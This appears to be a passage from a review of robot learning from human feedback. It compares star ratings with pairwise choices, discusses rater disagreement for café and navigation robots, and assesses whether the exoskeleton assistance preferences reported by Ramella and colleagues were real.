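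Stars and pairs differed most clearly in how people's standards changed. Several people in the star group gave five stars when the ball came close to the cup until the first success, and then only for hits. The paper counts six such people in a table but ten in the text. None of the 14 people in the pairs group whose answers it tabulates changed strategy. Most of them picked the movement that brought the ball closer to the cup, a rule that still works after the robot starts to succeed. Two people in the star group also admitted giving generous ratings to motivate the robot.

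However, changing standards may not explain the slower learning. The algorithm averaged the movements in each batch of ten, so their ratings relative to one another mattered most. A change in standards between batches should therefore do little harm, though a change within a batch would distort that batch.

Disagreement between people is harder to measure, because two people who end up with different controllers may have different tastes or may have had different luck in the search. The five judges of the café robot discussed what they wanted before they began and agreed on walking speed, few changes of direction and enough distance from people. This made their answers easier to combine but also removed much of the disagreement that a robot serving the public would face. The navigation raters had no such discussion, and even in Zara, SortCMA's best scene, about a third of them preferred the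 robot tuned with the hand-written loss.

Ramella and colleagues report that their eight wearers preferred distinct settings. But for five of the six features, the wearers' settings were spread about as widely as eight random picks from the allowed range would be. The exception was the time when help with straightening the hip peaked. All eight wearers ended up near the earliest time allowed, and they might have gone earlier if the range had allowed it.

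The validation test gives better evidence that the preferences were real. Ramella and colleagues changed the strength or timing of each person's preferred setting and asked them to compare it with the original. Most people consistently chose the original, but four did not when the change affected how gradually the help built up. The changes covered about two thirds of the allowed range, so these four may hardly care about that feature. Running the whole search twice with each person would show how much of the variation between people reflects their preferences. If one person's two results differed as much as results from two different people, the search would not yet be personalising the settings.
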